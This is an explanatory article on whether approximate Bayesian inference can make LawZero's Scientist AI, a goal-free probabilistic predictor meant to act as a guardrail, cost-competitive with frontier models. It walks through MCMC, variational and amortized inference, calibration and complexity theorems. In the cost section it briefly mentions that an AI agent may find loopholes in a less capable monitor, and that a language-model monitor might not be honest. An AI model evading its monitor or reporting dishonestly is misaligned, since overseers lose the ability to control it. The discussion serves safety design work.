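# Can approximate Bayesian inference keep pace with frontier AI?

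## What Bayesian inference computes and why it is usually approximated

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that has no goals of its own and answers questions with probabilities. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the same year, is trying to build it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system is given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. The system's first job would be to estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high. Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026), and the first working products are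 expected in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

A Scientist AI is supposed to give Bayesian probabilities, but nobody can compute these exactly for realistic problems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that exact inference is "typically intractable", meaning that as the problem grows, it takes more computation than any realistic budget allows. A working Scientist AI would therefore have to approximate. The leading language models it would compete with avoid this problem because they are trained end to end, which means fitting one network directly from inputs to outputs without an explicit model of how the data arose. Whether a Scientist AI can compete therefore depends on whether it can approximate Bayesian probabilities accurately and efficiently enough.

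### Bayes' rule on a wet lawn

Bayesian inference starts with a set of theories that might explain some data. Each theory has a prior, which is its probability before anyone sees the data, and a likelihood, which is the probability the theory gives to the data that turned up. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the theory's probability after the data are in:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

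The denominator, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the average probability of the data across all theories, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

To explain where the difficulty lies, Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass, and it is easy to put numbers on it. Suppose it rains overnight with probability 0.2, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.1, the two are independent, and either one is enough to wet the grass. In the morning the grass is wet. There are four combinations of causes to consider:

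| Rain | Sprinkler | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| no | yes | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| no | no | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column adds up to 0.28, which is the evidence. It rains in two of the rows, so the probability of rain given wet grass is (0.18 + 0.02) / 0.28, or about 0.71. If the owner then remembers leaving the sprinkler on, the probability of rain drops back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. An observer who didn't know about sprinklers would have given rain a probability of 1. The probability of rain therefore depends on the other possible causes of wet grass, even when the question doesn't mention them.

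Most questions put to a Scientist AI would be about some further fact, such as whether the lawn next door is also wet, rather than about the theories themselves. Suppose rain would certainly have wet that lawn, and without rain there is a 0.1 chance that the neighbour's sprinkler wet it. The posterior predictive is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors: 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 0.74. Using only the most likely theory would give 1. Bengio and colleagues base much of their safety case on this difference. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the average still gives a substantial probability of harm, whereas a system that uses only one explanation may report none.

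### Why the sum gets out of hand

Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows in the table, so n unstated causes produce 2ⁿ rows. That is about a million rows at n = 20 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ at n = 300. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds for the larger table, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

A sum with a huge number of terms can still be easy to compute if the model allows a shortcut. If 300 independent causes could each wet the grass, the probability of a dry lawn is the product of the 300 probabilities that each cause is absent, and the evidence, the probability of wet grass, is one minus that product. Such shortcuts tend to fail when the causes interact, as when cold turns the rain to snow, a dry week makes the owner more likely to water, or a broken pump rules out the sprinkler. The terms of the sum then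 no longer separate neatly, and no known method handles every such model quickly. Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, point to the same feature in models of human thought, where the hidden variables are numerous and often combinatorial.

Scientist AI faces the problem twice, because the theories themselves are also unknown. In the 2025 design, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the prior, then of two theories that fit the data equally well, the one that is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the other's posterior probability. That penalty keeps long theories from dominating, but the good ones still have to be found. A string of 300 bits holds fewer than forty characters of plain text, yet there are 2³⁰⁰ such strings. Bengio and colleagues say that enumerating all theories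 and averaging over them is intractable.

### Three ways to approximate

Approximation is possible because the numerator of Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, is usually quick to compute for any single theory. The denominator, called the evidence, takes longer to compute, but it is the same for every theory and so cancels in any comparison between two of them.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) exploits this cancellation to sample the posterior, using a long random walk that visits theories in proportion to their probability. On the lawn, a walk might start at "rain, no sprinkler". Each step picks one of the two causes at random and proposes switching it on or off. The walk always accepts a switch to a more probable combination, and accepts a switch to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products in the table, so adding the sprinkler to the rain succeeds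 one time in nine (0.02 / 0.18). In the long run, 64% of the steps are at rain alone, 29% at the sprinkler alone and 7% at both, and the calculation never uses the figure of 0.28. Gershman and Beck note that the error of such sampling shrinks toward zero as the samples accumulate, though this may take a great deal of computation. The walk can also get stuck. To pass from "rain only" to "sprinkler only" by single switches, it must go through the improbable "both", and in large problems the regions of high probability, known as modes, can be so far apart that the walk rarely crosses between them. MCMC does its computation after the question arrives, and a new dataset normally requires a new walk.

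Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimization. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts its settings until one member, Q, lies as close as possible to the posterior, P. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(z) × log [Q(z) / P(z)]

The sum runs over every combination z of the hidden causes. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. We can't minimize the divergence directly because we can't compute P. However, the logarithm of the evidence equals the KL divergence plus the evidence lower bound, which depends only on Q and the product of prior and likelihood, and that product takes little computation. Since the evidence is fixed, raising the bound lowers the divergence.

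The choice of family matters. A common one treats the hidden causes as independent of each other. On the wet lawn they are not independent, because if it did not rain, the sprinkler must have run. An independent Q that leaves both causes in doubt therefore gives some probability to "neither", which the posterior rules out, and the divergence becomes infinite. The best independent Q makes rain certain, although its true probability is 0.71, and leaves the sprinkler at 0.1, with a divergence of 0.34 nats. Minimizing the divergence in the opposite order, KL(P ‖ Q), puts rain at 0.71 and the sprinkler at 0.36. Each of these probabilities is correct taken alone, but together they give "neither" a probability of 18%. More computing time does not fix either error, because the true posterior is not in the family.

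Variational inference generally takes less computation than sampling but, like sampling, must be run when the data arrive. Companies have long used it. *A Hardware-oriented Approach for Efficient Bayesian Inference Computation and Deployment* (2026) lists skill ratings in multiplayer games and film recommendations on Xbox and Netflix among the industrial systems that rely on variational methods. For neural networks, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates MCMC as more faithful than variational inference but more computationally demanding.

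Amortized inference does most of the computation before a question is asked. In its simplest form, a programmer simulates a million nights from the lawn model and trains a network to predict from the state of the grass whether it rained. About 280,000 of the simulated mornings have wet grass, and it rained on about 200,000 of those, so a network that scores well will output roughly 0.71 for wet grass. It learns this posterior without anyone writing out the sum. The method is unnecessary for a problem this small, but it also works for models with thousands of possible observations, and one trained network can handle all of them. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the variational form of the method as a single approximation over a distribution of tasks.

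*Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews neural networks that took between a few minutes and a few hours to train and then typically estimated a model's parameters at least a hundred times faster than optimization or MCMC. One of its examples is a NASA satellite that takes about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) reports an MCMC run over 500 small simulated networks that took 33.43 minutes, or about four seconds per network. At that rate, MCMC would take 46 days on the same equipment to process one day of satellite readings. The amortized neural network in the same comparison came close to the MCMC answers but was less well calibrated on one quantity, the log-likelihood.

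How much computation a single training run saves depends on how widely the later questions vary. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) compares methods by what a user can change without retraining. Some networks accept more or fewer observations, and some also accept a new prior. One earlier system accepts the text of any probabilistic program, but it needs fitting to each task before it matches the accuracy of a standard MCMC sampler, which cancels much of the saving. A general question-answering machine would need a high degree of this flexibility. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless choose amortized inference for Scientist AI. Their network does the main computation for inference once, during training, with optional extra computation at the time of the query.

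### Checking a stated probability

When the exact posterior cannot be computed, one way to test an approximation is to check its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the statements a calibrated system rates at 70%, about 70% turn out to be true. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define an "honest" predictor as one that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic.

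A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be of little use. In the example above, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of overnight rain every morning, without looking at the lawn, is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who checks the grass and says 71% when it is wet and 0% when it is dry is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. Exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee calibration. If it really rains on only 5% of nights, the correct probability of rain given wet grass is about 0.34, but exact inference from a prior of 0.2 still gives 0.71. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior they aim for can itself be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a set of theories that leaves out the truth. A test against real outcomes therefore detects errors in both the model and the approximation, and separating the two usually takes simulated data for which the model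 is correct by construction.

For quantities such as a temperature or a dose, the matching test is coverage, which is how often intervals with a stated probability of containing the truth actually contain it. Suppose the correct posterior for a temperature is a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Its 90% interval runs from 16.7 to 23.3. An approximation with the right centre but a standard deviation of 1 gives 18.4 to 21.6 as its 90% interval. Across many such problems, the narrower intervals would contain the truth about 59% of the time. Both give the same best single guess, so a benchmark that scores only the guess would not detect the error.

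Bayesian methods also distinguish between reasons for being unsure. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce; the remainder is randomness in the outcome itself, which statisticians call aleatoric. Take a coin known to be fair, and another known to have either two heads or two tails, with even odds on which. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. With the first coin all the uncertainty lies in the outcome, and a thousand tosses would not change the forecast. With the second it is all epistemic, and a single toss removes it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the split as a sum:

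total variance = average over theories of the variance within each + variance between the theories' predictions

With heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance is 0.25 for either coin, but it comes entirely from the first term for the first coin and entirely from the second term for the second. A system that outputs only "0.5" omits this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to act now or gather more evidence.

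Approximation adds another source of uncertainty, which Bengio and colleagues call "computational uncertainty". It is the error in a stated probability that more computation, rather than more data, would reduce. Haußmann and colleagues count the error from imperfect training as epistemic, so usage is not settled, but a separate term is useful when discussing how much computation inference needs. Estimating the chance of rain from 100 independent draws from the lawn's posterior gives 0.71 with a typical error of about 0.045. Using 10,000 draws takes a hundred times the computation and reduces the typical error tenfold, to about 0.0045, without any new data about the lawn.

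## The case that amortized training makes Bayesian prediction affordable

Since 2023, Bengio has proposed amortization as a way to reduce the computation that Bayesian inference requires. In *AI Scientists* (2023), he argued that large neural networks had made very good approximations of the exact calculations possible. A network would generate theories one at a time, each with a frequency roughly matching its posterior probability, instead of listing every possible theory. A second network could then learn to answer questions by training only on the first network's output.

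MCMC can also generate theories in those proportions, given enough time. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), hoped a network would need much less time because it can exploit regularities in the problem. A network that has learned from thousands of lawns that owners water more in dry weeks can apply this to a new lawn, whereas a new MCMC run starts without that information. A larger network or a longer training run would improve the approximation without any new observations. Bengio also listed the "known inefficiency" of posterior inference among the problems the research still had to overcome.

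### A world model that trains an inference machine

The 2025 design has two learned parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues proposed training the world model with methods such as GFlowNets. A GFlowNet is a network that builds objects step by step, producing each one with probability proportional to a given score. Here the objects are theories, and the score is the theory's prior times its likelihood.

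The wet lawn shows how this avoids the long sum. Three explanations are possible: rain alone, the sprinkler alone, or both, with scores of 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. Let q be the probability with which the network generates an explanation, and let Z be a single number that it learns at the same time. If the network can build each explanation in only one order, a common GFlowNet loss for one explanation is

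loss = [log(Z × q) − log(score)]²

The loss is zero on all three explanations only if Z × q equals the score for each one. The three values of q add up to 1, so Z must be 0.28 and the values of q must be 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. These are the evidence and the posterior from the earlier table, but each training step uses only one explanation and never adds up the scores. Training also doesn't require examples drawn from the posterior, which nobody has.

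Bengio and colleagues call this a convergence property. At the global optimum, where the loss is zero, the network gives the correct conditional probabilities, and no other solution has a loss that low. The exceptions are questions whose premises contradict each other, which have no correct probability. Training soon covers every explanation when there are only three, but when there are 2³⁰⁰ it can cover only a minute fraction, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest from patterns in the ones it was trained on. It may therefore miss a good theory altogether, which Bengio considers the most serious kind of error.

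The world model then supplies training data for the inference machine. Each simulated case begins with a theory drawn from the world model and continues with events that the theory makes likely. Suppose the chance of overnight rain is 0.2 under 60% of the theories and 0.05 under the other 40%, with the sprinkler as before. Given wet grass, the probability of rain is 0.71 under the first kind of theory and 0.34 under the second. A network trained on simulated nights from both kinds will learn to output about 0.62. This is a little above the 60:40 average of 0.57, because wet grass is evidence for the theories in which rain is more likely. The network learns both the averaging and the adjustment from the mix of cases in its training data, so nobody has to program them.

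### One page of rules

Bengio and colleagues expect the simulated cases to greatly reduce the need for real data. They argue that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. Their main example is Go. Its rules fit on one page of code, yet they allow about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and perfect play is computationally infeasible. Even strong play takes a comparatively large neural network. By their account, DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman because it could train on games generated from the rules, and these games were more varied than the recorded games of human experts.

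They see the same pattern in physics. The basic equations take few bits to write down, and in principle a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could identify them. But predicting a molecule's properties from them takes compute-intensive simulations or a large network.

If the analogy holds, a Scientist AI needs only enough real data to pick out the leading theories, and it can simulate the rest. Bengio and colleagues point out that Wikipedia, and even the entire scientific literature, is small compared with the datasets that developers use to train language models. The supply of human answers ultimately limits the accuracy of a network that imitates them. Bengio and colleagues write that scaling the inference machine, however, is "only limited by computation, not by data".

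That argument is a good answer to the worry about running out of text, but the objection to Scientist AI is that it needs too much computation. The argument relies on computation to make up for limited data, with no estimate of how much is required. Go shows that the amount can be manageable, since a network can beat every human at a game that no computer can play perfectly. But programmers know the rules of Go exactly, and a simulated game takes little computation and ends in a clear result. A Scientist AI would have to learn its rules from data, and any mistake in them would carry over into the simulated cases.

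Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Model-based systems, which learn or receive an explicit model of their environment, lead in games and simulations, where the model is given, but have generally done less well when they had to learn it. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence. A system that relies on a single best-fitting model can discover "false treasures", strategies that work only in the model. A world model that maintains many theories should be less prone to this, though the 2025 paper has no experiment testing this at scale.

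The physics example raises another difficulty, because simulating a large molecule from quantum equations takes too much computation. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to adapt by favouring theories that are easier to compute with. The inference machine also has to estimate how well each theory explains the data. When a theory needs more computation than is available, the machine will tend to underestimate the fit, and the theory will lose posterior probability. The system would come to favour the approximations of chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules, and the concepts of biology for still larger objects. Human scientists do roughly the same, and it would limit the computation needed. But it also means that a true theory can lose probability because the machine lacks the computing power to evaluate it properly.

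### The Predictor and the Explainer

The 2026 design reorganizes these parts around a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements, and an Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that could explain them. Before training, software sorts the raw text into facts and claims. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. In an example from LawZero, the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 is a fact, whereas a forecast of global warming by 2035 is a claim. The Predictor still has to estimate how likely the forecast is to be true.

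A query has a context x and a statement y, and the Predictor, Q, returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true given x. It can answer directly, in a single pass through the network. For a more careful answer, the Explainer proposes a few hidden statements that bear on the question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system draws a true or false value for each one accordingly. The Predictor then answers the original question as if those values were known. After K such draws, z₁ to z_K, the system reports the average:

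Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Q(y | x, z_k)

For the earlier question of whether the lawn next door is also wet, the Explainer might propose the statement "It rained overnight", which is true in about 71 of 100 draws. Averaging the Predictor's answers over the draws gives about 0.74, the same as the exact calculation. The system reaches this answer by considering only one relevant statement out of the countless ones that might be true or false that morning.

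Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation, "not an independent source of truth". The reason lies in a basic rule of probability:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) × P(y | x, not z)

This holds for any statement z, so the Explainer's choice of statements would not affect a perfect Predictor's answer. Asking whether the lawn's owner is left-handed would waste time but leave the answer at 0.74. An imperfect Predictor benefits from statements that divide a hard question into easier ones, much as a proof sketch can make a conjecture easier to judge than the axioms alone. Poorly chosen statements can fail to reduce its error.

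The Explainer also runs during training. When a record shows someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the claim being true as one possible explanation for why the person made it. This trains the Predictor to assign probabilities to facts that nobody has observed directly.

### The right minimum, and reaching it

Training adjusts the Predictor to reduce an objective, J, which measures how far it is from the posterior. Requirement 3.34 of the 2026 paper sets the condition that J must meet. Writing Pₙ for the posterior after n training records:

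J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

Any discrepancy on any query therefore leaves the objective above zero. The prior and the training records are fixed, so the target is fixed too, and the Predictor approaches it through more computation rather than more data. Bengio and colleagues say this turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem.

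The requirement describes what J must achieve but gives no formula for it. In the lawn example, the GFlowNet loss meets an equivalent condition for three explanations whose scores are known. The Scientist AI would need an objective that does the same for an enormous range of questions in ordinary language, and that a computer can evaluate without being given the posterior.

Training also isn't guaranteed to reach an objective's minimum, even when that minimum is the right one. Bengio and colleagues assume that as training continues, the Predictor's answers come within a shrinking distance of the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it will receive in use (Assumption 4.13). They prove that, under this assumption, cases where the Predictor is highly confident and the posterior is not will become vanishingly rare. They note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor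 may still answer some unusual queries overconfidently.

The assumption doesn't specify how quickly training converges. A system that needed a billion years of training to become useful would still satisfy it. MCMC also converges in the limit, and Bengio and colleagues reject it as too slow, so convergence can't be what makes amortized inference practical. Amortized inference has to rely on generalization, the network's ability to answer well on questions and theories that weren't part of its training. Only experiments can show how far that ability extends.

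### Keeping the abilities of a language model

Even an affordable Predictor would attract few users if it lost the fluency and breadth of current language models. Claim 4.9 of the 2026 paper is that a Predictor can keep both. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The same information can be expressed as statements about what the next token is. For a text that starts "The grass is", one statement would be that the next token is "wet", another that it is "green", and so on through the vocabulary. A Predictor that gives the correct probability for each statement has reproduced the language model's output. Sorting the training text into facts and claims only adds labels, so it removes no information.

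Bengio and colleagues conclude that a successful Predictor would retain everything needed for next-token prediction, with the same architectures, data and computing power as a standard language model. Their argument that it would retain this information is convincing. The claim about computing power is less secure, because it covers only a Predictor that already approximates its target well, and the effort needed to reach that point is in dispute. They call the claim an engineering requirement and say they have not verified that current training procedures meet it.

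### Living with approximate answers

In Appendix C.2 of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable. Their accuracy guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. For a real system, they rely on the Explainer to reduce errors when a question arrives, and on safety margins to allow for the errors that remain.

Suppose a guardrail should block any action whose posterior probability of causing harm exceeds 1%, and the Predictor's answers almost always fall within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior. If the guardrail leaves a margin for this error and allows only actions that the Predictor rates below 0.6%, it will almost never allow one that it should have blocked. This is enough for many safety decisions, which depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

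The guardrail also blocks some acceptable actions. If the Predictor's error were a full percentage point, no action would pass, and the system would be safe but useless. The guardrail's usefulness therefore depends on the size of the Predictor's computational uncertainty, which Bengio and colleagues leave for future work to measure. In 2025 they suggested using existing statistical techniques to put confidence intervals around the Predictor's answers. These intervals would have to be reliable on the rare and dangerous queries the guardrail is meant for, but those are the queries for which a developer has the fewest known answers to check them against.

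### What Bengio expects it to cost

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio said he did not expect the cost of a Scientist AI to be "really significantly different" from that of current models. He reasoned that it would use the same raw data, the same kind of training by gradient descent, and whatever network architecture works best. Only the training objective and the processing of the data would change, so improvements that other developers make, for example to a model's memory, would carry over. He offered no measurements, and he added that trying the method out and scaling it up would have a cost of its own.

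The cost is different if a company keeps its existing AI agent and adds a Scientist AI to monitor it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this would double the computing cost, since the company would have to build two equally capable models, and Bengio agreed that this was roughly right. He pointed out that using a second full-size language model as the monitor also doubles the cost, and that such a monitor might not be honest. He thought a guardrail that specializes in predicting harm could be smaller. But he warned that an agent may find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself, and in 2025 he and his colleagues had required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A smaller guardrail seems unlikely to meet that requirement against a leading agent.

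Wiblin's estimate covers building the two models. Running them costs extra, and using the Explainer raises that cost. If the system averages over 100 sampled explanations, the Predictor has to answer the original question 100 times and also assign probabilities to the hidden statements. A company could reserve this process for difficult or dangerous cases and use the direct answer for the rest, which would keep the average cost down provided the system can tell which cases are difficult.

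Continuing to train an existing language model with the new objective and the relabelled data costs less than training one from scratch. Bengio thought this would probably work well enough to be worth doing, but his mathematical guarantees apply only to a model trained from scratch.

These estimates had little evidence behind them when Bengio and colleagues published the 2025 design. Researchers had tried the proposed methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier AI system's to generate. Bengio and colleagues knew of no one who had explored the newer algorithms for neural probabilistic inference at frontier scale. The estimate of similar cost therefore rests mainly on the shared architectures and training techniques. These have an excellent record at predicting the next token, but a network of the same size may need many more training steps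 to learn a harder objective.

Bengio went further in the interview and predicted that a Scientist AI would be more capable than a standard model built with the same data and computing power. One reason he gave is that it would reason in explicit steps that have to support the conclusion, like the steps of a proof, whereas a language model's written reasoning can be persuasive without being sound. Another is that a system that learns causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations, because the laws of physics stay the same even when the data looks different on the surface. Wiblin was sceptical, and asked why AI companies were not already investing in the approach if it was likely to perform better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. This may well explain the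 lack of investment, but nobody has yet run the test Bengio has in mind, which would compare models of the same size trained on the same data.

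## The case that Bayesian inference is too hard to compete

Sceptics doubt that a network can learn to give good Bayesian answers without using far more compute than Bengio expects. They point to proofs, published since 1990, that both exact and approximate Bayesian inference are hard in general. They also point out that researchers have had decades to build Bayesian methods into machine learning, yet the leading systems mostly do not use them.

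### A guest list as a Bayesian problem

The theorems concern Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents. The wet lawn is a small example, with arrows from rain and sprinkler to grass. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard.

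NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, with the running time growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. The best-known problem in NP is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a given list.

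Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that Cooper's result holds because a Bayesian network can encode any satisfiability problem. Suppose a host is choosing which of three guests to invite. Ann or Bob must come, Ann won't come without Cat, and Bob and Cat can't both come. In the corresponding Bayesian network, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each guest comes. Each condition has a variable that is true exactly when the condition holds, and a final variable is true only when all three hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists work (Ann with Cat, or Bob alone), so the final variable is true with probability 2/8, or 0.25. If no list worked, the probability would be zero.

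With 300 guests and a thousand conditions, a computer could still build the network almost instantly. Anyone with a quick method for exact inference could then solve the puzzle by checking whether the probability is above zero. The same approach works for every satisfiability problem, and therefore for every problem in NP.

The theorem rules out a quick method only if P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. Most complexity theorists believe it does, but the question was still open in December 2026.

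### Settling for an approximate answer

A small error would be acceptable for most purposes, and allowing one makes inference easy for some questions. To estimate the chance that a random guest list meets every condition, a program can flip the full set of coins 10,000 times and count how many of the resulting lists do. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the truth, however many guests there are.

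The difficulty returns when the question includes evidence. Suppose the host asks how likely Ann is to come, given that all the conditions hold. The simplest sampler discards every list that breaks a condition, and if only one list in 2³⁰⁰ works, it will discard everything it draws. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no cleverer method avoids this in general. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* gives the exact result: unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below any fixed limit smaller than 0.5. Answering 0.5 to every question already guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so even a slightly better fixed guarantee is out of reach. The result holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable.

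To see why, suppose an algorithm's error is always below 0.5. The host uses it to estimate the probability that Ann comes, given that all the conditions hold, and puts her on the list if the estimate is above 0.5 and leaves her off otherwise. If every workable list excludes Ann, the true probability is 0, so the estimate must be below 0.5. If every workable list includes her, the true probability is 1, so the estimate must be above 0.5. The host's choice therefore never rules out every workable list. The host keeps that choice fixed and repeats the process for Bob and each remaining guest. After 300 questions, the host has a list that works, if any list does. Huggins adds that, under standard assumptions, the result also holds for randomized algorithms, which only have to be right with high probability.

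This matters for Scientist AI because it answers every question by conditioning on an enormous training record as evidence, and any particular record of that size has a tiny prior probability.

Exact inference is probably harder still, because it involves counting. Multiplying the host's 0.25 by the eight possible lists gives 2, the number of lists that work. Such counting problems make up the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), and the hardest of them are called #P-complete. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting stays intractable even where finding a solution is trivial. For example, if every condition has the form "at least one of these two must come", the host can satisfy them all by inviting everyone, but no known method quickly counts the lists that would work. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*,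 note that a single call to a #P solver would be enough to settle any problem in NP or in a hierarchy of classes built on top of it.

All these results apply only to a network that someone has already written down. Ray Solomonoff's ideal, described in the 1960s, also covers finding the theories. His predictor averages over every computer program that could have produced the data, with much the same penalty on length as in the 2025 design for Scientist AI. No computer can calculate this average exactly, even with unlimited time. Some programs run forever without producing the data, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. Running more programs for longer brings the estimate closer, but no general method can compute the remaining error. Capping each program's length and running time makes the average computable, but the search still grows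 exponentially with the permitted length.

### Where inference is easy

In a summary of their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that fully optimizing their objective may need "very large compute resources" but that more modest resources can approximate it. Cognitive scientists had earlier also appealed to approximation when critics asked how a brain could carry out intractable Bayesian calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximation alone doesn't make these calculations tractable. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, which is NP-hard. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

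Yet approximate methods often run fast and work well. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that these methods succeed on problems that happen to have a helpful structure, and that an exact method would also succeed on many of those problems. Anyone who claims that a Bayesian model is tractable should therefore say which structure makes it so.

The best understood structure is low treewidth, which roughly means that the network resembles a tree. To measure treewidth, we link any two parents that share a child, ignore the direction of the arrows, and sort the variables into overlapping groups that themselves form a tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, under the best possible grouping. If rain on each of 300 days depends only on whether it rained the day before, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible weather histories, but the treewidth is 1. An algorithm can work along the chain two days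 at a time, using 299 tables of four entries each, or 1,196 entries in all. At a treewidth of 100, the largest group alone has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations.

Exact methods seem unable to avoid this problem. In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of high treewidth. Their proof assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time, a stronger assumption than P differing from NP. They leave open the possibility that some networks of high treewidth have another feature that an algorithm could exploit. According to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022), treewidth has remained a determining factor in the complexity of exact algorithms for almost 35 years.

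A network describing everything a Scientist AI might know would almost certainly have a high treewidth. But many questions may depend on only a small part of it, just as whether the neighbour's lawn is wet depends mainly on whether it rained. The Explainer's design assumes that this is usually true, and that a neural network can learn which few statements matter.

Approximation also becomes easier when nothing in the network is close to certain. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. On the original lawn, rain always wets the grass, and the grass is never wet without a cause. If those probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the largest would be only 19 times the smallest. Dagum and Luby found an efficient randomized algorithm for networks in which this ratio stays moderate. But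 Kwisthout points out that the guarantee also requires few observed variables, and that the problem is NP-hard again without that limit. A Scientist AI would have many observations, and some of its facts, such as theorems and the outputs of programs, follow from others with certainty.

Chakraborty and colleagues offer a more useful exception. They count a method as practical if it is quick given a tool that solves satisfiability problems. Such tools exist and can solve many very large problems, though nobody can guarantee that they will solve all of them. Most of the usual ways of relaxing exact inference remain hard by this standard, but estimating a probability to within a chosen factor of the truth, with high probability, becomes practical. So does deciding whether a probability is above or below a threshold, as long as either answer is acceptable in a narrow band around it. A guardrail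 with a safety margin needs just this kind of decision. To use the result directly, though, someone would have to write the question as a logical formula, and a Scientist AI's statements are in ordinary language.

### Why Bayesian methods are not already standard

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, raised the practical objection in *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a thread about Bengio's 2024 proposal. One of them compared Bayesian methods with ensembles. An ensemble is a handful of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and the spread of their answers gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The commenter argued that training an ensemble already amounts to drawing a few samples from the posterior, and asked why Bayesian methods weren't in wide use if they improved on that.

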